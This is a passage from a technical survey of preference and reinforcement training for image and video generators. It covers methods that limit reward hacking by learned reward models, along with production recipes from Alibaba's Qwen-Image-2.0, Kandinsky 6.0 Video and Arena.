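The normalization argument can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO normalizes win rates too. If the VLM ranks four pictures consistently, their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and their advantages are again −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, however similar the pictures are. Win rates make a difference when one score stands out. Scores of 0.70, 0.71, 0.72 and 0.90 give advantages of −0.70, −0.58, −0.45 and 1.73, so training mostly reinforces whatever made the last picture score so high. With win rates, the last picture's advantage falls to 1.34 and the third picture's rises to 0.45, so training reinforces the third picture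 too. Limiting the influence of outliers may be a large part of the benefit.

The fourth row of the table shows a control experiment that kept UnifiedReward as the scorer and only converted its scores into win rates. The example pictures drifted much less toward the dark style, so win rates help. But the full method beat ordinary training on UnifiedReward by 5.8 points, and this change accounts for only 0.7 of them. The other 5.1 came with the switch to a VLM that compares pictures directly.

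Automatic scores were also poor at detecting the damage. The model trained on HPSv2 produced oversaturated example pictures, yet PickScore, ImageReward and an aesthetic scorer, none of which were used in its training, all rated it above the original model. UniGenBench did show a decline, including a drop from 84% to 75% in following the requested style. Adding a CLIP score to HPSv2 during training reduced the oversaturation but did not eliminate it.

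### A clipping rule that had stopped working

Wang, Liang and colleagues, from Sun Yat-sen University, Kuaishou's Kling team and elsewhere, found a problem in GRPO's clipping of the probability ratio ρ, which is meant to limit how far one batch of pictures can change the model. Let m be the difference between the two models' means, μ_new − μ_old. The sampler drew x′ = μ_old + σ√Δ z, and substituting this into the formula for the ratio gives

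log ρ = m · z / (σ√Δ) − ‖m‖² / 2σ²Δ

The first term averages zero because z is random noise, but the second is never positive. So as soon as the model changes, the ratio falls below 1 more often than it rises above 1.

For a picture with a positive advantage, clipping takes effect only when the ratio exceeds the upper limit. In the researchers' measurements of Flow-GRPO, no ratio exceeded that limit at any sampling step, but many fell below the lower limit at the last step. Clipping therefore restrained learning from low-scoring pictures but not from high-scoring ones.

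Their correction adds the second term back and multiplies the result by σ√Δ, which leaves m · z. The ratios then centre on 1 and have a similar spread at every step. Gradients had also differed by a factor of about 20 between sampling steps, with the largest at the low-noise end. The researchers rescaled the loss to reduce this factor to about 2.5.

They compared the corrected and ordinary versions after the same number of training steps, without a KL penalty. Quality here is the average of three learned scores (HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward), with the untrained model set to 1:

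| Model and training reward | Reward, ordinary | Reward, corrected | Quality, ordinary | Quality, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, GenEval | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, PickScore | 23.1 | 23.3 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, lettering | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| FLUX.1-dev, GenEval | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| FLUX.1-dev, lettering | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

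The correction preserved more quality at about the same reward in every case. On Stable Diffusion, however, two of the three corrected models still scored below the untrained one. The PickScore row again shows the limits of automatic measurement, because the ordinary version scored 1.16 for quality while drawing nearly identical faces. Human evaluators also favoured the corrected models on image quality, in comparisons of 100 pairs each for GenEval and lettering.

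Wang, Liang and colleagues acknowledge that better clipping can't repair a flawed reward model. They suggest larger reward models such as RewardDance's as the next step, but warn that these would slow training down because GRPO has to score so many pictures.

### Retraining the reward model against better pictures

In November 2025, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, proposed updating the reward model during training. The researchers, from the National University of Singapore and ByteDance, had noticed that many high-quality pictures get low scores from existing reward models. They therefore collected reference pictures and kept track of how PickScore rated them. When the generator's pictures scored higher on average than the references, they took this as a sign of hacking and trained PickScore to tell the two apart:

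L = −average of log R(reference) − average of log( 1 − R(generated) )

The more the generator exploits a flaw, the more its pictures differ from the references, which makes the flaw easier for the reward model to learn to penalize. Unlike ByteDance's earlier rounds of retraining, this method needs no new annotations. For lettering, the reward is a fixed rule that can't be retrained, so the researchers added a term for similarity to a reference picture.

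They tested the method on Stable Diffusion 3. Its PickScore rose from 21.70 to 22.78, almost the same as the 22.82 that Flow-GRPO reached. With a KL penalty, Flow-GRPO reached only 21.84. Twelve expert evaluators compared pictures for 100 prompts. They preferred the new method to Flow-GRPO on image quality in 70.0% of comparisons, and with the lettering reward they preferred it on aesthetics in 85.3%.

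Some bias survived the retraining. The model trained on PickScore produced more attractive images than the original model, but lost some image quality. The researchers then replaced PickScore with DINO, a vision model trained without human preference labels, and added a small classifier that learned to distinguish reference images from generated ones. Evaluators preferred the resulting model's images to the original's on aesthetics in 72.4% of comparisons. The images also improved in quality and matched the prompt better.

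The references in these experiments were eight pictures per prompt, generated by Alibaba's Qwen-Image. Qwen-Image is a much stronger generator than Stable Diffusion 3, so part of the improvement probably comes from imitating it. The DINO version also beat ordinary fine-tuning, with win rates above 70% on both aesthetics and quality, so imitation can't explain all of the improvement. A company whose own model is among the best has no stronger generator to supply references, but it could use selected photographs, as Kandinsky Lab did, with the same risks.

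### Pass or fail labels for video

In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tried to make video reward models harder to exploit. They were from Huazhong University of Science and Technology, Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Tencent's Hunyuan team and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences.

Annotators often disagree about which of two similar clips is better. The researchers instead asked whether a single clip passes or fails on one criterion, such as whether bodies keep their shape. In a test with five annotators, agreement was 77% on pass or fail and 55% on comparisons. Corrected for chance agreement, the scores were 0.49 and 0.35. Any clip that passed can then serve as the winner against any clip that failed, even if the two came from different prompts. The researchers labelled 250,000 training clips this way.

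They also changed the Bradley–Terry loss. The ordinary loss raises winners above losers but doesn't restrict how scores differ among the winners. A reward model can therefore give very high scores to a few good clips that share some irrelevant feature, and a generator will learn to produce that feature. To prevent this, the researchers added pairs in which both clips passed and treated them as ties. If d is the difference between the two scores, the loss for a tie is

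L = −½ [ log σ(d) + log σ(−d) ]

It is lowest (0.69) when the scores are equal and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. They left out pairs in which both clips failed, since one failure can be much worse than another.

The reward models trained with and without ties were about equally accurate, at 78.3% and 77.6%. But when the researchers used them to train HunyuanVideo with DanceGRPO, the one trained with ties raised the generator's score more on an automatic test of how realistic people look. HunyuanVideo scored 0.843 before this training, 0.869 after training with the reward model without ties, and 0.900 after training with the reward model with ties. A reward model's accuracy on labelled pairs therefore doesn't fully predict how well it will train a generator.

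Training on ties appears to conflict with Wang, Li and colleagues' advice to spread out the rewards within a group. If every clip in a group passes, a reward model trained on ties will score them almost equally, and GRPO will magnify the small differences that remain. The conflict is smaller when a group contains both passes and failures, because similar scores for the good clips then prevent any one of them from dominating the update.

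Lian and colleagues also tested reward models that answer "yes" or "no", the format ByteDance favours. When judging how well clips matched their prompts, these models gave many clips identical scores and were only 31% accurate on videos from unfamiliar generators. A new design that combines information from several layers of the VLM reached 60%. Enlarging the reward model from 1 to 8 billion parameters helped more than enlarging it from 8 to 14 billion, whereas ByteDance had still seen clear gains at 26 billion.

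They judged their finished videos mainly by automatic scores. Training a generator on VideoAlign's motion score raised that score from −0.10 to 0.16, but training one on their own reward model raised the same score to 0.33. A generator normally does best on the score it trained on, so the VideoAlign run may have stalled. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) reports a similar result with reward gradients. Video training on VideoAlign peaked at step 500 and then got worse, while training on feedback from a VLM kept improving until step 1,500.

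### An extra reward for clean pictures

In January 2026, Hong and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles (one also at Arena) tested whether combining rewards prevents hacking. They trained Janus-Pro on HPS together with the object detector, expecting each to cover faults that the other missed. The two rewards together gave steadier and more moderate improvements than either alone. But training still favoured HPS, and the oversaturated colours and broken structures persisted because neither reward detects them.

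They therefore built an artifact detector by prompting Qwen2.5-VL-7B, without retraining it. They first asked it simply whether the picture contained unrealistic artifacts. A language model then examined the detector's mistakes on about 200 labelled pictures and rewrote the question, and they kept the versions that worked best. The final question lists irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate surrealism. The reward is the normalized probability of the answer "no". The detector scored the clean picture higher in 80% of the 202 test pairs.

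Training the 7-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro on HPS alone lowered GPT-4o's rating of its realism from 0.55 to 0.47. Adding the detector raised that rating to 0.66 but lowered the aesthetics rating from 0.65 to 0.58, still above the original model's 0.55. Hong and colleagues attribute the lower aesthetics rating to less exaggerated colour.

Model judges produced all of these benchmark scores, and Janus-Pro generates pictures differently from the diffusion models that most companies sell. The detector is also a fixed reward model, so longer training might exploit its flaws too. Because it is one reward among several, a picture with an artifact can still score higher overall than a clean one if it does well enough on the others. The vetoes in Arena's later recipe are meant to prevent this.

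### Applying the KL penalty selectively

Other researchers kept the KL penalty but changed where or how strongly it applies. *GARDO* (December 2025) reports that penalizing only about 10% of the pictures, those with the least certain rewards, is enough. The method also updates the reference model during training so that the penalty doesn't eventually stop progress.

*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) applies an adaptive penalty to DiffusionNFT. Without the penalty, the model tended to put its subjects on plain white backgrounds. The penalty made these backgrounds less common while rewards stayed high.

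A selective penalty depends on identifying which rewards are unreliable. GARDO estimates uncertainty using existing reward models, so if all of them fail to detect a warped tennis racket, the image may not count as uncertain.

### Drift away from realistic images

In August 2026, Han, Liao and colleagues at Westlake University, Zhejiang University and Kuaishou's Kling team offered a more general explanation in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*. Realistic images make up a tiny part of all possible arrays of pixels, and we can imagine them as a thin curved surface, or manifold, in a much larger space. Pre-training teaches a generator to produce images on that surface, but the researchers argue that preference training can push its images off it.

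In theory, DPO shouldn't do this, because its ideal solution only reweights the original model's probabilities, so a picture that had zero probability still has zero. But DPO for flow matching, or FlowDPO, adjusts these probabilities only indirectly, by changing the velocities that carry noise to a finished picture. Like Diffusion-DPO, it can reduce its loss simply by getting worse at the rejected picture, even if that moves its results off the surface.

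Han and colleagues prove that a small update takes a picture off the surface if any part of the movement it causes points away from the surface, but not that every FlowDPO update does this.

Their remedy, ThermoDPO, adds a term for the preferred picture. With D for the change in error since training began, as in Diffusion-DPO, and E for the model's current error on the preferred picture, the version they tested is

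L = average of τ log( 1 + e^((D(winner) − D(loser))/τ) + e^((1 − t)² E/τ) )

Without the last term, this is the ordinary DPO loss on a different scale. The last term grows when the model gets worse at the preferred picture, even if it worsens more on the rejected one. This term counts most near t = 0, where the picture is almost finished. The temperature τ controls the balance between the two terms.

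The researchers first tried this on a toy problem, in which a small network generates points on a curved surface in three dimensions and two raised areas are the preferred regions. A smaller β lets FlowDPO move further from the original model:

| Method | In a preferred region | On the surface | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowDPO, β = 1 | 92.0% | 0% | 0% |
| FlowDPO, β = 100 | 43.4% | 88.2% | 37.7% |
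| FlowDPO, β = 1, with KL penalty | 51.7% | 87.4% | 45.7% |
| Fine-tuning on preferred examples only | 93.6% | 88.3% | 83.4% |
| ThermoDPO | 92.7% | 92.2% | 87.6% |

FlowDPO with β = 1 moved almost all the points directly above or below the preferred regions, but none stayed on the surface. This would be a success under a reward based only on horizontal position. The KL penalty kept most points on the surface but prevented much of the learning.

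ThermoDPO's advantage over fine-tuning was less clear on real images. The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on pairs chosen for correct lettering. FlowDPO raised lettering accuracy from 0.59 to 0.70 but lowered the GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.46. ThermoDPO raised both, to 0.87 and 0.65. Simple fine-tuning on the preferred pictures reached 0.74 for lettering, but had the best GenEval score, 0.70, and beat ThermoDPO on two learned scorers. In a small human evaluation with 30 prompts, people generally preferred the visual quality of ThermoDPO's pictures to that of the other methods' pictures.

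These experiments used fixed sets of pairs, so they don't test whether the same remedy works for GRPO or other methods that generate new pictures during training. Drift also can't explain every symptom. A model that draws the same attractive face for every prompt may still produce only realistic pictures, so measuring their distance from the surface would not reveal the loss of variety.

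## Two full production recipes: Qwen-Image-2.0-RL and Kandinsky 6.0 Video, 2026

Companies often name a training method in reports on their own products without explaining how they applied it, but in 2026 two developers published much fuller accounts of preference training for a finished model. Alibaba's account, published in June, covers its image model Qwen-Image-2.0. Kandinsky Lab's, published in October, covers Kandinsky 6.0 Video, which generates short clips with sound.

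### Alibaba's five rewards

Qwen-Image-2.0 generates and edits pictures with the same network. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes five rounds of pre-training, followed by supervised fine-tuning and preference training. The resolution rises from 256 to as much as 2,048 pixels during pre-training. Alibaba also runs a largely automatic system that collects failures from tests and users and sorts them by cause. Alibaba adds pre-training data to fix gaps in the model's knowledge and changes the prompt rewriter when a request was misinterpreted. It changes the rewards only when the system attributes a failure to preference training.

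Xu and colleagues trained two versions of the model, one to generate pictures and one to edit them. The generating version had three rewards, for alignment, aesthetics and portraits. The alignment reward measures only how well a picture matches its prompt. It checks first for the right objects in the right number, then for the right attributes, then positions, and finally actions and poses. A picture of two cats gets a low score if the prompt asked for three, however well it does on the other points. The aesthetic reward covers composition, lighting and texture.

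The developers added the portrait reward because they found general aesthetic training insufficient for pictures of people. They took prompts from high-quality portraits, and annotators rated the resulting pictures for facial attractiveness and for realistic skin and hair. The reward model also checks for wrong finger counts, distorted features and unnatural proportions. It scores pictures on a particular taste in faces as well as on errors that everyone would recognize, and that taste shapes the pictures users get.

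The editing version had two main rewards. The reward model for instruction-following received the original picture, the request and the result. It separated the core of the request from lesser requirements and checked both, along with the coherence of the whole picture. All the rewards described so far came from fine-tuned VLMs in Alibaba's Qwen family, which write out their reasoning. These VLMs often missed slight changes in a person's face, so the developers added a separate face identity model that compares faces using embeddings, the lists of numbers a network computes from a picture.

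### Absolute ratings and pairwise choices

Xu and colleagues collected two sets of human judgements to decide how to train the reward models, using pictures from the same pool of generators. For the first set, annotators chose between two pictures for the same prompt. For the second, they rated single pictures from 1 to 5, once for quality (such as clarity, lighting and texture) and once for fidelity (correct structure and no visible signs of AI generation). Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the same kind of VLM on each set and used both versions to train the generator.

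The VLM trained on ratings gives each possible rating a probability, and the reward is the expected value:

R = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + 3 × p(3) + 4 × p(4) + 5 × p(5)

Suppose the probabilities for one picture are 0.05 for a rating of 2, 0.25 for a 3, 0.50 for a 4 and 0.20 for a 5. The reward is 0.10 + 0.75 + 2.00 + 1.00 = 3.85. For another picture they are 0.45 for a 3, 0.50 for a 4 and 0.05 for a 5, which gives 3.60. The most likely rating is 4 in each case, so a reward based on that rating alone would be the same for both pictures.

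The developers concluded that ratings work better and used them for all their VLM reward models. Their evidence is a visual comparison on three prompts (an autumn hillside, a lighthouse and a doctor), in which the generator trained on ratings produced pictures with finer texture and fewer faults. They report no human votes or accuracy figures for the two reward models.

The two groups of annotators also had different instructions, as well as different answer formats. Those who chose between pictures had to put faithfulness to the prompt and structural distortion ahead of texture and beauty, so some of their choices contain no information about texture or beauty, whereas those who gave ratings judged quality directly. Different instructions for the pairs might have narrowed the gap.

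Xu and colleagues attribute the result to the extra information in a rating, which records how good a picture is, not just which of two is better. However, group-based training uses only the differences between scores within a group, so adding the same amount to every score would not change the update. Ratings can therefore help only if they teach the reward model to judge the order of the pictures in a group, and the gaps between them, more accurately. They may do so because they are more consistent than comparisons. In SoliReward's experiments on video, annotators agreed more often when they judged single clips than when they compared two. But Pref-GRPO got its best results from a VLM that compared pictures directly, so it remains unclear whether ratings are better.

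### What failed without the guards

Xu and colleagues present the losses of both Flow-GRPO and DiffusionNFT, and call their own method GRPO-based without specifying which loss it uses. They generated their training pictures with an ordinary deterministic sampler, which suits DiffusionNFT but not Flow-GRPO. Either way, they had to decide whether to use classifier-free guidance when generating the pictures, when computing the loss, or both. They tried three combinations:

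| Guidance when generating | Guidance in the loss | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Unstable training, then incoherent pictures |
| No | No | Rising rewards, but loss of styles, famous faces and other world knowledge |
| Yes | No | Stable training that preserved the model's abilities |

They chose the third option, using guidance to generate the pictures but not in the loss. Guidance makes the pictures coherent enough for the reward models to judge reliably, and leaving it out of the loss makes training more stable and saves computation.

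The guidance formula may explain why using it in the loss causes problems. With a weight of 4, the guided velocity is four times the prediction with the prompt minus three times the prediction without it. A change of 0.01 in the prediction with the prompt therefore changes the guided velocity by 0.04, and the loss pushes the two predictions in opposite directions. The developers say only that training both together is difficult. They again support their choice with example pictures, for four prompts.

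Another safeguard was to train on only some of the 40 sampling steps, mainly the noisiest, because training on all of them had led to reward hacking within a few iterations. But fine texture, which the aesthetic and portrait rewards are meant to improve, forms mostly in the later steps, so training mainly on the noisiest steps may also limit how much it can improve.

The developers also filtered their prompts before training. The base model generated a group of pictures for each candidate prompt, and the developers kept the prompt only if the difference between the highest and lowest reward exceeded a threshold. A prompt whose pictures all score between 3.9 and 4.0 gives the model little to learn from compared with one whose scores run from 2.5 to 4.5. The filter also reduces the problem of illusory advantages in groups with nearly equal scores. However, the developers describe filtering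 only before training, and a prompt that gave varied results at first may later give uniformly good ones.

### Combining rewards on different scales

Several rewards have to become one advantage for each picture. Xu and colleagues normalize every reward within its group before adding them:

A = sum over rewards of w × ( R − group mean of R ) / group standard deviation of R

The weights w add up to 1. Suppose in one group the instruction-following scores range from 2 to 5 and the face identity scores from 0.80 to 0.95. If the developers added the raw scores, face identity would barely affect the total. Normalizing each reward separately makes the ranges comparable.

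Normalizing each reward before adding them can give different results from normalizing their total, even when the rewards are on the same scale. For example, a group might have two pictures and two rewards, each 1 for passing a test and 0 for failing it. If the first picture fails both tests and the second passes one, the totals are 0 and 1. If the second passes both, the totals are 0 and 2. Normalizing the totals gives advantages of −1 and 1 in both cases, so the second picture gets no extra credit for passing both tests. Normalizing each reward and then adding gives −1 and 1 when the second picture passes one test, but −2 and 2 when it passes both.

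*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by NVIDIA researchers, describes this loss of information. In its tests on language models, normalizing each reward separately worked better than normalizing the total in tool use, mathematics and programming. Alibaba cites the paper as its inspiration, although DanceGRPO had already computed separate advantages in 2025.

Liu, Dong and colleagues also found that weights don't reliably set priorities. If one reward is much easier to raise than the others, the model may improve mostly on that one, whatever its weight. They had more success with a conditional reward, which counts only when a more important reward has passed a threshold.

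Alibaba's formula has no such condition. Suppose the weights are 0.5 for alignment, 0.3 for aesthetics and 0.2 for portraits. A picture with normalized scores of −1 for alignment and 1.5 for each of the others gets −0.5 + 0.45 + 0.3 = 0.25. Training would reinforce this picture even though it follows the prompt less closely than the group's average. The alignment model limits the score of a picture that lacks a requested object, but the other rewards can still compensate.

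Alibaba varies the reward weights by type of prompt to keep one style from taking over every kind of picture. The portrait reward counts for more on portrait prompts, and alignment counts for more on prompts that ask for lettering. The report doesn't give the weights or test the model without this adjustment.

### Merging two specialists by on-policy distillation

After preference training, Alibaba had one model that was good at generating pictures and another that was good at editing them. It combined them by on-policy distillation, in which a student learns from teachers while following its own sampling path. The student starts as a copy of the base model. It generates a picture, and at each step the program gives the same noisy picture xₜ to the teacher for that task. The loss is the squared difference between their velocities:

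L = average of sum over steps of ‖ v_student(xₜ, t, c) − v_teacher(xₜ, t, c) ‖²

The student learns what the teacher would do after the student has gone slightly wrong. Training only on the teacher's pictures would leave out the states that the student's own errors lead to. The teacher provides much more information than a reward, since it supplies a target for every value at every step instead of one score per picture. This stage needs no reward models. It also builds guidance into the student by training it to predict the teacher's guided velocity in a single pass.

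Xu and colleagues justify the loss with a known bound on the distance between two models' outputs:

distance ≤ e^K × √( squared velocity difference, averaged over the student's pictures and added up over t )

K measures how sharply the teacher's velocity changes between similar pictures. A student that matched the teacher exactly along its own path would produce the same distribution of pictures. If the match is only approximate, the guarantee can be weak because e^K may be very large.

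Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-OPD*, arrive at nearly the same loss from the noisy sampler used in GRPO. At each step, student and teacher draw the next picture from normal distributions with the same variance, so the KL divergence between them depends only on their means. Substituting the formula for the sampling step gives

KL = (Δ/2) × ( 1/σ + σ(1 − t)/2t )² × ‖ v_student − v_teacher ‖²

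This is the same squared difference with a weight that depends on the noise level.

Xu and colleagues also tried training one model on both tasks with all the rewards. This mixed model improved on the base model, but in their example pictures, the distilled model has sharper details and follows prompts more accurately. When editing portraits, the mixed model still changed people's faces or left complex edits unfinished. The developers blame competition between the objectives, but they publish no scores for the mixed model.

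Fang and colleagues measured such competition on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium by adding one reward after another:

| Rewards used in training | GenEval | Lettering accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| GenEval | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| GenEval and lettering | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| The same and PickScore | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| The same and DeQA, which scores image quality | 0.73 | 0.83 |

They then distilled separate specialists into one student. It scored 0.93 on both tests, close to the GenEval specialist's 0.94 and slightly above the lettering specialist's 0.92. The student averaged 0.90 over four measures, compared with 0.82 for mixed training. Part of this difference comes from the student's starting point, a merger of the specialists' weights. Mixed training from the same merger reached 0.84. The student also had an extra teacher for visual quality on every prompt, so the comparison doesn't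 isolate the effect of distillation.

Later experiments support distilling separate specialists into one student, but also show the limits of this approach. In a two-reward test in *FlowMap-OPD* (2026), the distilled student had passed both specialists by update 300, while joint reinforcement learning had levelled off below both by update 1,400. Those 300 updates don't include training the specialists, which can take longer than the distillation. In *Simplifying and Improving On-Policy Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion* (2026), some specialists remained better than the combined student at their own tasks. *Self-OPD* (2026) trains no teachers and reports matching or beating distillation from them, so separate specialists may not be essential.

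Alibaba also divides training among its teacher models differently from these experiments. Its teachers specialize by task, and the generation teacher had already trained on the alignment, aesthetics and portrait rewards together. Distillation therefore avoids conflicts between generation and editing, but not among those three rewards.

### How much Qwen-Image-2.0 improved

On Qwen-Image-Bench, Alibaba's own benchmark, which is scored by an automatic judge, the model's overall score rose from 55.23 to 57.84. This moved it from just below FLUX 2 Max to just above ByteDance's Seedream 5.0, but still well behind OpenAI's GPT Image 2, which scored 64.69. Creative generation improved most, by 6.72 points, followed by real-world fidelity, by 4.29. Aesthetics and alignment, which had their own reward models, each gained only about 1.6 points.

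The arena results are stronger evidence because they come from human votes. The generation rating rose by 78 points, with the largest gains in 3D modelling (93) and photorealism (91). The editing rating rose by 93 points, from 1256 to 1349, which implies that voters would prefer the trained version in about 63 of 100 comparisons.

Both tests compare the model before preference training with the finished version. They show that the whole procedure worked, but how much each part contributed is unknown. The developers tested the rating format, guidance and distillation only by looking at pictures, and they report that the prompt filter improved efficiency but give no figures. Alibaba has since published a successor, Qwen Image 3.0, cited in *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026).

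### Separate rewards for picture and sound

Kandinsky Lab faced a different conflict because its new model generates video and audio together. *Kandinsky 6.0 Video* (2026) describes a Lite version with 3 billion parameters and a Pro version with 29 billion, both of which make five-second clips. Each has one stream of layers for video and another for audio, and the two exchange information through cross-attention. Before preference training, the developers fine-tuned separate copies on 11 subjects, such as animals and people speaking, and averaged the copies' weights.

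Preference training for Kandinsky 6.0 Video adapts a method from *OmniNFT* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which extends DiffusionNFT and was developed for LTX-2, another model that generates video with sound. Zhang and colleagues generated 1,400 clips and found that in nearly half of them, either the video or the audio was better than the group's average while the other was worse. Giving such a clip a single advantage penalizes good sound because of a bad picture, or reinforces a bad picture because of good sound.

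Kandinsky Lab uses eight rewards in three branches:

| Branch | Reward | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | HPSv3 | Preference score for images | 1.5 |
| Video | VideoAlign | Video quality | 1.0 |
| Audio | AudioBox Aesthetics | Sound quality | 0.5 |
| Audio | CLAP | Match between sound and text | 1.0 |
| Audio | Whisper | Intelligible, correct speech | 0.5 |
| Synchronization | AV-desync | Timing of sound and picture | 0.5 |
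| Synchronization | AV-align | Agreement of sound and picture | 0.75 |
| Synchronization | LatentSync, gated | Lip movements, adjusted for speech | 1.5 |

The last reward multiplies the lip-sync score by 0.5 + 0.5s. Here s is 1 minus the share of words that Whisper, a speech recognition model, gets wrong, with a minimum of zero. A lip-sync score of 0.8 gives a reward of 0.8 when every word is correct and 0.4 when none is. This lowers the reward for moving a character's lips in time with gibberish.

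The program subtracts the group's average from each score, as Alibaba does, but then divides by the standard deviation across the whole batch of prompts or by 0.1, whichever is larger. This prevents tiny differences in score from becoming large advantages. For example, scores of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 can give advantages only between −0.15 and 0.15, whereas dividing by the group's own standard deviation would give advantages between −1.34 and 1.34.

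The program then adds the weighted advantages separately for each stream:

A(video) = video rewards + synchronization rewards

A(audio) = audio rewards + synchronization rewards

It limits each sum to between −5 and 5 and converts it into the number r that DiffusionNFT needs:

r = ½ ( A/5 + 1 )

Suppose a clip's weighted advantages are −2.0 for video, 1.5 for audio and 1.0 for synchronization. The video stream gets −2.0 + 1.0 = −1.0, so its r is 0.40. The audio stream gets 1.5 + 1.0 = 2.5, so its r is 0.75. The network divides the clip into units called tokens, and every video token receives 0.40 and every audio token 0.75. Training therefore moves the model away from the clip's video and toward its audio. If all three advantages were added into a single sum, the total would be 0.5 and every token would receive an r of 0.55, so training would move the model slightly toward video that was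 worse than average.

Synchronization has the largest total weight in both streams, with 2.75 against 2.5 for the video rewards and 2.0 for the audio rewards.

Even with separate rewards, the video loss changes the audio part of the network, because the video layers use information from the audio layers. To limit this, Kandinsky Lab blocks or reduces the gradient from the video loss to the audio layers in the first 11 of the Pro model's 60 blocks and reduces it in the last ten. Zhang and colleagues had reduced it only in the early layers of LTX-2. Their settings did not transfer directly, so Kandinsky Lab ran its own tests to find where video training disturbed the sound.

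The method also gives up to 1.5 times as much weight to the parts of the picture that the audio layers attend to, which are often faces, hands and musical instruments.

### Training without guidance

Kandinsky Lab used captions from 2,984 clips as training prompts, in Russian or English with equal probability, and sampled clips with speech more often. For each prompt, the Pro model generated ten clips in 20 sampling steps each. Like Alibaba, the lab concentrated training on the noisiest steps, in this case the first eight.

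Unlike Alibaba, Kandinsky Lab generated the clips without guidance and also left guidance out of the loss. When Alibaba tried this combination, its model lost styles and famous faces. Kandinsky Lab doesn't report the same problem, possibly because it trained only LoRA matrices, which amount to 0.69% of the Pro model's parameters, whereas Alibaba wanted a method for training all of a model's weights. A KL penalty also kept Kandinsky close to its fine-tuned version, though its weight was only 0.0001. But Kandinsky Lab didn't specifically test whether the model had lost styles or well-known people, so it could have missed the problem.

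They averaged the total reward over five rounds of training and chose the version with the highest average. This avoids choosing a version that scored well in one round by luck, but it doesn't protect against reward hacking, which also raises the average.

### Ablations and human comparisons

The separate tests of each component come from Zhang and colleagues, who added the components to LTX-2 one at a time. Lower is better for the timing error:

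| Version of LTX-2 | Visual quality | Audio quality | Timing error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 2.04 | 5.20 | 0.57 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 3.21 | 5.52 | 0.41 |
| With separate advantages | 3.26 | 5.40 | 0.32 |
| With reduced gradients as well | 3.25 | 5.92 | 0.33 |
| With extra weight on important regions as well | 3.33 | 5.72 | 0.27 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning accounts for most of the gain in visual quality. Separate advantages mainly improved timing but slightly lowered audio quality, which recovered when the researchers reduced the gradients. The match between video and text did not improve. The visual quality and timing measures also served as rewards, so these results can't rule out that the model exploited them.

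Kandinsky Lab's clearest automatic result is for speech. Preference training reduced the share of wrong words from 23.5% to 12.4% for the Pro model and from 17.9% to 12.7% for Lite, as measured by Whisper, a speech recognizer that had also supplied one of the rewards. On a public set of test sentences, the Pro model's rate fell from 25.1% to 18.0%. The lab later used a different speech recognizer to compare the finished models with LTX 2.5, but gives no result from it for the model before preference training.

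The human evaluation avoids this problem. Annotators saw two anonymous clips for the same prompt, first without sound and then with it, and answered separate questions about each quality. The developers collected about 200 or more comparisons per question. On prompts with speech, annotators preferred the trained Pro model's synchronization in 41% of comparisons and the fine-tuned version's in 17%, with the rest tied. The trained model also did better on visual quality, realistic motion and following the visual part of the prompt.

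It also improved on general prompts and on clips that start from a picture, although preference training used only text prompts. This is much better evidence that the training works than Kandinsky Lab published for its previous image model, but it doesn't show which of the eight rewards were necessary.

The developers also checked whether the gains remained after distilling the model into a faster one, which needs 10 network passes instead of 100. Annotators found the two about equal for clips generated from text. For clips generated from an image, they preferred the faster model by 57% to 43% on both faithfulness to the image and lack of artifacts, with ties split evenly between the two models. Distillation reduced the time to generate a standard-definition clip on an Nvidia RTX 4090 from 955 to 235 seconds.

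Kandinsky's results against other companies' models varied by criterion. Annotators preferred Seedance 2.0's visuals but Kandinsky's speech. Google's Veo 3.1 Fast was better at following prompts and had better sound overall, while Kandinsky had fewer visual artifacts. MiniMax H3 beat Kandinsky on most criteria, including visual quality, motion and overall success at the task.

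## Checklists and vetoes against reward hacking: Arena's recipe, October 2026

Alibaba and Kandinsky Lab add their rewards together, so a high score on one can offset a low score on another. In October 2026 Arena published a recipe that limits this. Arena runs a public leaderboard, where users have cast millions of votes on recent image models. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, used these votes to improve FLUX.2-dev, a 32-billion-parameter model from Black Forest Labs, and Ideogram 4, a 9.3-billion-parameter model from the Toronto company Ideogram. Ideogram (2026) released its model's weights in June, although commercial use requires a paid licence, according to The Decoder's *Ideogram 4.0 drops as an open-weight model with native 2K resolution*.

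Stage 1 of the recipe trains the model on a preference reward and two checklists. Stage 2 repeats the training with guards against the exploits that appeared in Stage 1, and Stage 3 averages the weights of the two resulting models. The researchers trained LoRA matrices with DiffusionNFT for up to 150 rounds, generating 24 images for each of 48 prompts per round.

Arena took 10,000 training prompts from its users and had a language model remove editing requests, very short prompts and obscure names. When Arena trained on 100,000 unfiltered prompts instead, the result was 3.6 points worse.

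They measured progress on another 1,000 prompts, using Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to compare each trained model's pictures with the untrained model's. Gemini compared every pair in both orders, and a pair counted as half a win if the two results disagreed, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement.

### A reward model trained on 5 million votes

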